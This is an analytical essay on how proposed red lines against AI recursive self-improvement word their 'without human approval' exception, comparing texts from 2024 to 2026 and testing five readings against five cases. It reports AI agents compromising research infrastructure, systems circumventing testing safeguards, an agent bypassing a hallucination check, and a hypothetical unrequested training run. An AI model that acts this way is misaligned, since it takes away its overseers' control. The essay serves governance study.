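# The "without human approval" clause in proposed bans on AI self-improvement

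## Where the approval clause comes from and what it says

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would then need to invent nothing more, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

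Recent accounts of recursive self-improvement (RSI) focus less on a single machine than on a company's research department. Fortune (2026) describes RSI as AI systems doing a substantial share of the design and training of their successors. At frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, a model writes code, proposes a change to the training method and runs the experiments. The company then uses that change to train a later model, which does the same work better. This loop speeds up only if each round adds more research ability than the next round's harder problems use up, and chip shortages or long training runs can hold it back even when no person is involved.

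The fear of losing control is partly about the pace of development. In July 2026 more than a thousand AI company staff wrote to the US government, warning of a real risk that development "accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune reported that they also worried about how RSI interacts with misalignment, when a system's goals differ from those its developers intended. A misaligned model that helps to design its successor could pass on the misalignment, and fewer people would be close enough to the work to notice. In a post reported by Daily Sabah, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it expects self-building AI to bring benefits in science and healthcare but warned that humans could lose control.

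### Red lines

One response to a danger of this kind is a red line, a limit on AI behaviour or use that is meant to hold whatever the benefits of crossing it. Most regulation involves weighing harms against benefits, but red lines are set in advance, for harms so large or so hard to reverse that nobody should weigh them case by case.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, distinguishes limits on what people may do with AI from limits on what AI systems may do. A ban on giving an AI system nuclear launch authority is the first kind, and a ban on self-improvement is the second. When a reader of the online announcement suggested that the most important line would be superintelligence itself, the reply was that a red line should also cover its precursors, which is why there is one on self-improvement.

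*Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, gives a more theoretical reason for having red lines, which is that they are meant to protect people when an AI system's internal safeguards have failed. The paper contrasts them with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which describe how a robot behaves when it works properly. On this view, a rule against unapproved self-improvement cannot depend on the AI system's willingness to ask for approval.

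### The Beijing statement

The approval clause, the words "without human approval" or something close to them, entered the debate through a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The meeting was the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China and the West. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted it with the Beijing Academy of AI. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, among those who called for the red lines. HongJiang Zhang and Huang Tiejun, the founding and current chairmen of the Beijing academy, also took part, as did the governance scholars Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto. On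 the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to FAR.AI.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines, on self-replication or self-improvement, power seeking, weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. The first, headed "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", concerns an AI system's ability to "copy or improve itself". No system "should be able to" do this "without explicit human approval and assistance". A second sentence extends the rule to "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

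That second sentence covers a model that builds a separate successor, which is the main form RSI takes in practice. Without it, a developer could argue that a model which designs and trains a stronger model has not improved *itself*, since its own weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same. The sentence also goes slightly beyond improvement, because it covers new systems of only similar ability.

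Taken literally, the phrase "should be able to" restricts what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. A model that could retrain itself unaided would already violate the clause, even if it had never done so without permission. To comply, a developer would have to build the system or its surroundings so that the improvement cannot go ahead until a person approves it.

The phrase "approval and assistance" sets two conditions: a human must consent to the work and also take part in it. Someone who signs off on a research project that AI systems run from the first idea to the finished model has approved it without assisting, so on the plain wording the project stays forbidden even if everyone concerned has consented. It is hard to know how much importance the drafters attached to "assistance". They defined neither term, and a broad reading could count paying for the electricity as assistance,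 in which case no present-day system could fail that condition. They also left open who the approving human is, what that person has to know, and whether one approval covers a single change or a year of changes.

Self-improvement is the only one of the five Beijing red lines with an exception for human approval. Approval would not, for example, permit an AI system to substantially help someone design weapons of mass destruction. The exception is odd because a red line is supposed to hold whatever the benefits, and it makes the limit on self-improvement depend almost entirely on what approval involves. The fifth red line helps somewhat, because approval means little if the system has misled the person giving it. That red line would prohibit systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how able or likely they are to cross the other four.

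The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly, through testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross the lines. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds and to make market access depend on compliance, but they did not ask anyone to keep a record of approvals.

### How the wording changed

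The wording of the clause soon began to change. In FAR.AI's announcement, published within a week of the meeting, the scientists want to prohibit the development of systems that can "autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". The word "autonomously" replaces the reference to approval and assistance. Zeng and colleagues, summarising the Beijing red lines in a table, keep "approval and assistance" but drop "explicit".

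Zeng and colleagues also thought the Beijing list "somewhat ad hoc", though a first step, and proposed four red lines of their own. The one nearest to the approval clause bars AI systems from *independently* conducting research that poses substantial risks to humanity or has no clear benefit for human well-being. Human authorities would oversee each stage of any such research that did go ahead, which is closer in spirit to "assistance" than to "approval". The proposal's weak point is that it allows the research where it is crucial for further AI development, and a frontier developer could make that case for most of what it does.

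The Global Call brought the idea to a much larger public. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, started it with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba. The signatories urge governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026, but the text they signed does not specify what those lines should be. The red line on self-improvement appears only as one of several examples in the accompanying questions and answers, where the organisers also say that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line.

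The Global Call's example would prohibit developing and deploying AI systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers credit it to a consensus of Chinese and US scientists, presumably the Beijing one. It keeps the word "explicit" but changes the wording in three ways. "Approval" has become "authorization", which suggests permission in advance from someone entitled to give it, whereas approval might come afterwards and from anybody. "Significantly" has been added, which exempts small improvements without indicating how small. The largest change is that "assistance" has been dropped, so a wholly automated line of research, which the Beijing wording prohibits, becomes acceptable once a human authorizes it.

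The phrase "without explicit human authorization" is also grammatically ambiguous. It can apply to the self-improvement, so that the ban covers systems able to improve themselves without authorization. It can also apply to the development, so that nobody may build a self-improving system unless a human has authorized them to build it, which is close to requiring a licence.

### From approval to safety

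On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development to agree on international red lines, as reported in The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). On 14 September he sent an open letter to governments and AI companies. As background to the letter, The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) describes the outcry after an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI could escape human control, and the proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies coordinate a slowdown.

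Press coverage of Türk's letter focused on other demands, such as mandatory reporting of serious incidents. His request about RSI is known mainly from campaigners who welcomed it. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, paraphrases it as a request that countries press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately, until the research to make it safe has been done. Türk also objected to letting any company "decide by itself which risks the world must accept" (quoted in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026). This bears more directly on approval. If he is right, consent from inside the company that profits from an improvement cannot be enough.

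AI Safety Connect issued its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a civil society text, on 24 September during the UN General Assembly, in the same week that more than 27 heads of state and government called for AI to remain under human control. Its central demand, to limit RSI "until it can be done safely", does not mention approval, although some of the organisations that had circulated the approval clause supported the statement. CeSIA and The Future Society, two of the three groups behind the Global Call, were among its organisers, and FAR.AI, whose project had hosted the Beijing meeting, signed it.

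| Text | What it restricts | What lifts the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, March 2024 | A system's ability to "copy or improve itself", or to create others of similar or greater ability | "explicit human approval and assistance" |
| Zeng and colleagues, own proposal | Independent AI research that is risky or lacks clear human benefit | Importance for further AI development, with human oversight at each stage |
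| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 (example only) | Developing and deploying systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves | "explicit human authorization" |
| Türk, 14 September 2026, as Brakel paraphrases him | Companies' use of RSI | Completion of the research that would make it safe |
| AI Safety Connect, 24 September 2026 | RSI | The point at which "it can be done safely" |

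The 2024 and 2025 wordings make self-improvement depend on human approval, while the two from September 2026 make it depend on knowing how to do it safely. A company that approves a reckless step, openly and in writing, satisfies an approval clause but fails a safety condition. Once researchers had shown how to do RSI safely, the safety condition would no longer prevent AI systems from improving themselves without anyone's consent, which an approval clause would still forbid. The later wordings also use a softer verb, since to "limit" RSI is to allow some of it.

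Someone still has to judge whether the "safely" condition has been met. AI Safety Connect and its co-signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold, with independent verification, and to create an authority that makes developers demonstrate the safety of their most capable systems. This would include systems used only inside the company, where most AI-run AI research happens. A body that decides whether a developer has met the threshold is, in effect, giving or withholding approval. Unlike the earlier texts, this proposal puts the approver outside the company and gives it a standard to apply.

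The Global Call's earlier wording does not specify which human must give authorization, and developers' staff already approve the AI-run research they pursue. Someone at the company chooses the goal, grants the computing budget and starts the training run, no matter how much of the work in between AI systems now do. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic has said it is plausible but uncertain that AI will reach a stage where it designs the next generation of AI with little human involvement, and OpenAI has predicted this will happen by March 2028. If an employee's approval counts as explicit human authorization, both companies could reach that stage without violating the Global Call's limit.

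A reader raised much the same problem in a comment under the Global Call's announcement. The reader pointed out that AI labs already used AI to write code, help design hardware and run evaluations, so perhaps the line was aimed only at fully autonomous self-improvement. But then a human who rubber-stamps the AI's decisions would satisfy it, and might not slow an intelligence explosion by much. The clause forbids something frontier developers intend to do only if "improve itself" or "approval" means more than any of these texts specifies.

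## What counts as an AI system improving itself

The Beijing statement's phrase "improve itself" suggests a single system that changes its own inner workings. Language models seldom do this. A separate program adjusts a model's weights during training, and the weights usually stay fixed after release. Improvements that come from a model's research usually appear in a successor model.

The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, sorts self-improvement research by what the system changes: the training data, the weights, the code of an agent (a model with tools that let it act on its own), the computing infrastructure or the whole research process. In each case, a system proposes a change, runs it, checks the result and keeps the versions that pass for the next round. In SEAL, a research system from 2025, a model writes its own training material, and a training program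 then uses it to update the model's weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent rewrites its own code, but its underlying model doesn't change. An agent can also keep a file of lessons from past tasks and read it before the next one, which changes neither weights nor code.

Whether a change counts as self-improvement depends on what the system includes. If the system is only the weights, an agent that rewrites its own code has not improved itself. If the system is the whole agent, with its code, tools and notes, then saving a useful note counts, and the approval clause covers trivial changes. In July 2026 the start-up Weco presented its AIDE² project as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Over eight days one agent rewrote the code of another, and the result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. The two agents were different programs,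 so this counts as self-improvement only if they form one system.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects to the word "self". He argues that what people call self-improvement is a set of automated replacements for particular tasks, each only as good as the signal that guides it. He quotes a technical paper that treats every improvement loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". A test that code either passes or fails is a good signal of this kind, but no signal that simple can indicate whether a research question is worth asking.

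Salvaggio also doubts that the loops work well. He cites an experiment in which models were given research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, but not the papers themselves. The researchers who had submitted the papers then graded the results. The models handled the engineering but failed at most of the rest, and they kept pursuing approaches that plainly weren't working. This evidence covers only the models of mid-2026, and better ones could change the result. His point about the "self" doesn't depend on it, and that point raises a more practical question for anyone drafting a ban about which judgments people still make in the loop.

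"Improve" is no easier to define. A recommender system that retrains every day on its users' clicks improves itself in the ordinary sense, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 points out. The improvement becomes recursive only when it makes the system better at improving itself. For example, an agent starts a recursive loop when it changes its own tools and prompts so that its next round of changes goes faster, but not when it only becomes more capable of fixing bugs. The Beijing wording doesn't make this distinction, so on its face it covers the recommender system too.

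Test scores don't settle whether a system has improved itself either. The Darwin Gödel Machine bypassed a check for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and some of the speed-ups in AIDE² turned out to be spurious. Other changes make training cheaper without affecting the model's abilities, but the company can spend the savings on a bigger model.

Defining improvement by a change's purpose is more workable than defining it by results. Under a results-based definition, nobody would know whether a change needed approval until somebody had tried it, and trying a training method means training a model. Under a purpose-based definition, an improvement step is one identifiable change to a model, its training data, its training method or its tools that is meant to make the model or its successor more capable. This excludes most safety fixes, but the boundary is blurred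 because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful.

### What developers report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality.

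The share of code an AI writes is a poor measure of who makes the decisions. Anthropic reports that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In an experiment it published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

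The research group Epoch AI proposed a finer measure in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It is modeled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks that make up research at a frontier developer, in six categories that run from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Each task is rated on how far current AI automates it.

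| Rating | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of it and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
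| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct course and approve the outputs |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an intelligence explosion, and that future systems might make progress using methods that look nothing like human research.

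Anthropic applied the scale to its own work and published the results in September. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and more than 90% is at "collaborates" or higher. The share Claude leads was below 1% in February, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026).

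An obvious weakness of the method is that a Claude model rated Claude's role in the work, using a scale its designers consider subjective. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. The line between "collaborates" and "leads" also depends on what counts as "close direction". Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to attribute to the grading alone, unless the grading changed.

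The definition of level 4 includes approval, so a person approves the output of any task that Claude "leads". A clause that required only approval would therefore not affect any of Anthropic's reported work. Hadfield, who took part in the Beijing meeting, and her co-authors object that the definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. Correcting the AI's course might even satisfy the Beijing condition of human "assistance".

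OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports different measures. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. Before June, its agents' total running time had been less than its staff's working time. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These interventions are evidence of assistance more than of approval, since someone who helps a stuck agent has not necessarily accepted the result. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

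OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that, according to an OpenAI employee, the company had already largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people directing the AI systems that run the experiments. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's next goal, set for March 2028, as an automated researcher that could set its own research questions and experiment with less human input, though OpenAI still promises human supervision.

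For Google, Bodkin and colleagues cite only the share of new code, which is at least 75% at all three companies. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up part of the training of Gemini, the model family AlphaEvolve runs on.

### Where to draw the line

Developers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Some count any AI feedback on how to improve a model, while others require AI that works towards improvement fully autonomously, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). RSI is not new under the wider definition. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press, Fortune's source, that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

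Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have defined recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. In June, the company defined it as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and added that "we are not there yet". Amodei has described RSI as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, he wrote that it "is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". Both statements can be true, but a ban on RSI would apply to Anthropic today under Amodei's definition and not under the company's.

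The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* distinguishes "AI R&D automation", the growing delegation of research to AI systems, from recursive self-improvement (RSI), the end point at which the process needs no human intervention. An approval clause that applied only to RSI in this sense would have no effect until a developer could automate the whole process, and approval would matter long before that. Scribner defines RSI as AI building better versions of itself "without human guidance". If guidance includes approval, a ban on RSI "without human approval" states the same condition twice.

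*Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, finds broad agreement that systems capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI) need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, who directs the institute's AI security research, asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The second question is more useful for a ban, because regulators could apply a rule about configurations without first agreeing on what RSI is. Such a rule could, for example, require approval wherever an agent has the means to start a training run.

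Others prefer a scale to a single threshold. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes a proposal by 35 researchers for five levels of self-improving AI. A scale helps describe gradual change, but whoever writes a ban must still choose the level at which it starts.

Bodkin and colleagues define a "contribution" as a meaningful unit of research for which a person or team is accountable and which changes the organisation's products or beliefs. A contribution might be a new dataset or a change to the training recipe, and it can consist of hundreds of agent runs. Its purpose and effect make it a single unit, regardless of its size or how much of the work AI did. A contribution is close to an improvement step, but the term also covers work that only changes what a company believes.

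A precise definition can be too narrow, however. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the intelligence explosion people worry about. A ban on models that update their own weights would be easy to state, but it would miss nearly everything that Anthropic and OpenAI report doing.

### Five test cases

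Five cases bring out the differences between these definitions:

1. An engineer accepts training code that an AI system wrote, and the company uses it to train its next model.
2. A model generates training data for its successor under a recipe that people agreed in advance. Nobody reads most of the data.
3. Hundreds of agents work for a month and propose a new training method, which a manager signs off.
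4. A deployed model keeps updating its own weights from experience. The developer designed the update process but does not review each update.
5. Agents start a training run that nobody asked for, with computing power that the company gave them for other work.

| Case | Does the system change its own weights? | Does it help to make a successor? | Does it act without human intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
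| 1. AI-written training code | No | Yes | No |
| 2. Data for a successor | No | Yes | Only within the agreed recipe |
| 3. A month of agent research | No | Yes, if the company uses the method | Only until the sign-off |
| 4. Continual weight updates | Yes | No | Yes, once deployed |
| 5. Unrequested training run | Only if the run trains the agents' own model | Yes, if the run produces a more capable model | Yes |

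A ban based on the middle column would cover ordinary AI-assisted programming, because case 1 meets that test. Cases 4 and 5 meet the test in the last column most clearly, but a ban based on that column could exclude most of what developers now say they do.

Case 1 is everyday work at frontier developers. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code faster while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, though Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up. If an engineer uses code improved this way in a real training run, the AI has helped build its successor, but a person chose the task and could have rejected the code.

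In case 2, people control the method and the model supplies the content. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) says that developers already train agents in simulated workplaces with tasks and scoring rules, and that AI agents increasingly help build these environments. The method can stay the same from one generation to the next while the data gets better or worse, or passes on a flaw from the first model, and someone who approved the method has not seen any of this.

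Developers are moving toward case 3. In a post that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption at which hundreds to thousands of agents run and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". He places Anthropic one step short of this stage and "pushing toward" it. Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors was a small version of case 3, though people picked the problem for the agents. Bodkin and colleagues would treat the whole month's work as one contribution and hold the manager accountable for it, provided the manager both directed the work and accepted the result.

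Case 4 is the only one that clearly fits the literal words "improve itself", but it may be the furthest from RSI. The model does no research and builds no successor, and its updates resemble those of a recommender system that learns from clicks. The process becomes recursive only if the updates also make the model better at learning. Even without recursion, people end up using a model that differs from the one the developer tested.

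Case 5 is the clearest breach of any approval clause. It also exposes a gap in the definition of a contribution, which requires an accountable person, because nobody directed this run or accepted its results. Agents have acted outside their permissions before. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 it temporarily shut down the service in which it ran training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

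A real example of case 5 might still be hard to recognise, because someone may have asked for the improvement without asking for the training that produced it. For example, a researcher might tell an agent to raise a model's score on a coding test, and the agent might decide that the quickest way is to train the model further.

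## Weak and strong readings of "without human approval"

Critics can argue that the approval clause leaves a ban on AI self-improvement with nothing to forbid:

1. The ban forbids only self-improvement that no human has approved.
2. Any responsible human's consent counts as approval.
3. Staff at frontier developers consent to all the research that their AI systems do.
4. Therefore the ban forbids nothing that frontier developers now do.

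The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and each premise has some support. The wording exempts approved work. Neither the Beijing scientists nor the organisers of the Global Call specified which human must approve it, so an engineer seems to qualify as well as a government does. As for consent, Anthropic's staff approve the outputs of tasks that Claude "leads", at least according to the definition of that rating, and OpenAI's staff still decide whether to scale up or pause a system.

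A reader raised the same worry about rubber-stamping under the Global Call's online announcement, in an exchange with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA and was one of the call's lead organisers. The reader also considered two alternatives. One was to measure how autonomous a developer's research is and draw the line at "only somewhat autonomous". The other was to ban a dangerous level of ability regardless of research methods, measured by how well AI agents run small businesses or manage long software projects. Both would replace the approval condition, since neither depends on whether anyone consented.

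### How approval differs from supervision and veto

Approval is easy to confuse with weaker kinds of human involvement. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. In that case, a change that needs approval does not go ahead.

With notification, a person learns about the change, but it goes ahead whether or not they agree. A supervisor can watch the work and correct it, but the work continues when the supervisor isn't watching. Someone with a veto can stop a change, but only if they notice it and act in time. Failure to object means only that nobody used a veto, and if agents make a thousand changes overnight, that may be because everyone was asleep. Consent after the fact requires a deliberate act, but the change has already taken effect, so refusing means undoing it, which is hard if the changed model has already helped to train another.

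Public statements on AI often move between these notions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* refers to "explicit human authorization" in its list of examples, but on the same page its organisers summarise the Beijing line as opposing systems that replicate or evolve "without human oversight", which is closer to supervision. In 2024, 27 governments and the European Union signed a ministerial statement at the AI Seoul Summit. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they listed among severe risks the ability of AI systems to act autonomously "without explicit human approval or permission". They were describing autonomous action in general and did not prohibit it.

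A declaration issued in July 2026 uses a veto instead of an approval requirement. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that participants in an assembly recommended preventing fully automated RSI "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt" it. A developer could meet that condition with a good monitoring system and an off switch, then let the research run for months without asking anyone. In one respect the condition is more demanding than an approval clause, since a person can approve a process that nobody can stop.

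The word "explicit" in the Beijing and Global Call wordings at least means that silence does not count as approval. This matters when staff work the way Boris Cherny of Anthropic has described, in which people "monitor by exception" and step in only when something looks wrong. They have explicitly approved only the few things they looked at and accepted, and have merely not objected to the rest.

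Some proposals deliberately use more than one of these notions. Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, sorts self-improving AI into five levels and would in principle ban *unsupervised* development at the highest, full RSI. It also proposes four gates that a change must pass before it takes effect. At the deployment gate, a human must *approve* every major change. The proposal thus requires supervision of the research and approval of its products. The article does not define a major change.

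### Five readings

Even with silence and mere supervision excluded, "without human approval" can mean very different things. Here are five readings, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Someone started the process.** A person chose the goal and set the AI systems to work on it.
2. **Someone signed the result.** A person also accepted what came out.
3. **Someone signed each step beforehand.** A person gave separate consent to every improvement step before it took effect.
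4. **Someone who understood the step and could refuse it signed.** The consent also came from a person who knew what the change did and was free to turn it down.
5. **An independent body did so.** The understanding and the power to refuse belong to an organisation that does not profit from the improvement.

Each reading includes the conditions of those above it. Otherwise, a manager's signature on a finished model would be enough to excuse a training run that agents had started on their own, and an independent body with no understanding of the work would count as a better approver than an engineer who fully understood it.

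The first three readings concern when a person consents and to what, while the fourth concerns the person who consents. Bodkin and colleagues defend something close to the fourth, arguing that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless" and that developers can meaningfully follow the Beijing line only if people understand the work and answer for it. But understanding a change does not make someone free to refuse it. An engineer may see exactly what is wrong with a change and still sign off on it because the launch date is fixed and someone else makes the decision.

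The table applies the five readings to the five test cases. "Permitted" means that the case, as described, would not violate the ban.

| Case | Someone started it | Someone signed the result | Someone signed each step beforehand | The signer understood it and could refuse | An independent body approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI-written training code | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Only if the engineer understood the code and was free to reject it | Forbidden |
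| 2. Data for a successor | Permitted | Only if someone accepts the finished data or model | Only if the recipe counts as the step | Only if understanding the recipe is enough | Forbidden |
| 3. A month of agent research | Permitted | Permitted | Only if no change took effect before the sign-off | Only if the manager also understood the method and could refuse it | Forbidden |
| 4. Continual weight updates | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
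| 5. Unrequested training run | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

On the weakest reading, the ban covers only runs that nobody asked for, so the critics are nearly right. Requiring a person to sign off on the result is enough to extend the ban to a model that keeps updating its own weights, because the updates never end and nobody reviews them.

The conditional answers in the middle of the table mostly depend on what counts as one step. In case 2, people approved a recipe, and the model then produced data that nobody read, so the step had prior approval only if it was the recipe rather than the data. In case 3, the agents may have improved their own tools in the second week and used them for the rest of the month. Those changes would have taken effect long before the manager saw anything, even if the new training method was not used until someone approved it.

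The last column shows the opposite problem, that a reading strict enough to give the ban any effect may also make it unworkable. An independent body would have to approve the training code in case 1, which is ordinary work at companies where AI now writes most of the code. No outside body could examine every such change, so the strongest reading is practical only for large steps, and someone would have to define "large".

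### What AI researchers think of red lines

Many AI researchers doubt that any precise red line would correspond to the danger. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had left one, nine were academics and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. According to the paper's abstract, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, but Bodkin and colleagues count only 14 in its chart who rated the risk as serious or primary.

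The participants were divided on whether red lines are a good response, and even supporters saw difficulties. As mentioned earlier, a forecasting researcher at a non-profit warned that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger. A score on a particular test is easy to check but may have little to do with the danger, whereas "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. An employee of a frontier developer expected that getting people to verify their compliance would be "a nightmare". Others worried about timing, since a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. Another employee thought that AI might cross a line fixed in advance and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal".

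Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. One wanted "mandatory reporting and monitoring" so that people could make informed decisions as the technology developed, which in the terms used above means notification and supervision instead of approval. A former employee of a frontier developer made the case for red lines better than most of their supporters do, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

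The survey is weaker evidence about the approval clause than about red lines in general. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response if crossed, which is more like an alarm than a ban with an exception. They had an optional question about a treaty barring AI systems from copying or improving themselves "autonomously", and they put the Beijing wording to only some participants. The sample was small and not random. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 accepted, including ten whom the team found through its own contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. The interviews also took place before Anthropic and OpenAI reported how much of their research AI now does.

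An approval clause only partly avoids the specification problem. Nobody has to describe every dangerous improvement in advance if a person can judge each one when it arrives. But the approver has to actually judge, which the two weakest readings don't require, and defining "approval" precisely raises the same problem again. An inspector can easily check for a signature, but a signature may have little connection with the risk. The approver's understanding has more to do with the risk but is much harder to check, although lawyers in other fields have had to devise tests for whether a human decision was real.

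### Replies to the argument

Even if the ban forbids nothing developers now do, as the argument concludes, it still forbids something that might happen without their choosing it. Nobody starts the training run in case 5, so that run violates the clause on every reading. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint appeal by heads of state and government published by the President of the Republic of Finland, says that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities. Neither is self-improvement, but an agent that gets round a safeguard during a test might also get round a limit on how it uses computing power.

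A critic can answer that no developer wants case 5 either, so a company gives up nothing by agreeing to forbid it. But premise 1 treats the ban as a rule about what AI systems do, while the wordings from IDAIS and the Global Call restrict what they are able to do. Under those wordings, a developer is already in breach if its agents hold the credentials to start training runs and only their instructions keep them from starting one unasked, even if a manager has consented to every run so far.

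That could affect current practice. OpenAI has reportedly automated most of the training of its experimental models, so its agents presumably have some means of starting runs. An inspector could investigate whether a technical barrier prevents them from starting an unrequested run, or only their training and habits. Huxiu's article proposes a barrier of this kind, which would control AI systems' access to key resources. A ban that required one would still impose a real requirement, even if it accepted any employee's consent.

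The premise that any responsible human can give the approval is the easiest to attack. If something is "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", as the Global Call's organisers put it, a team leader's approval does not make it acceptable. But neither does a government's, so the idea of a red line can't settle which exception the drafters intended.

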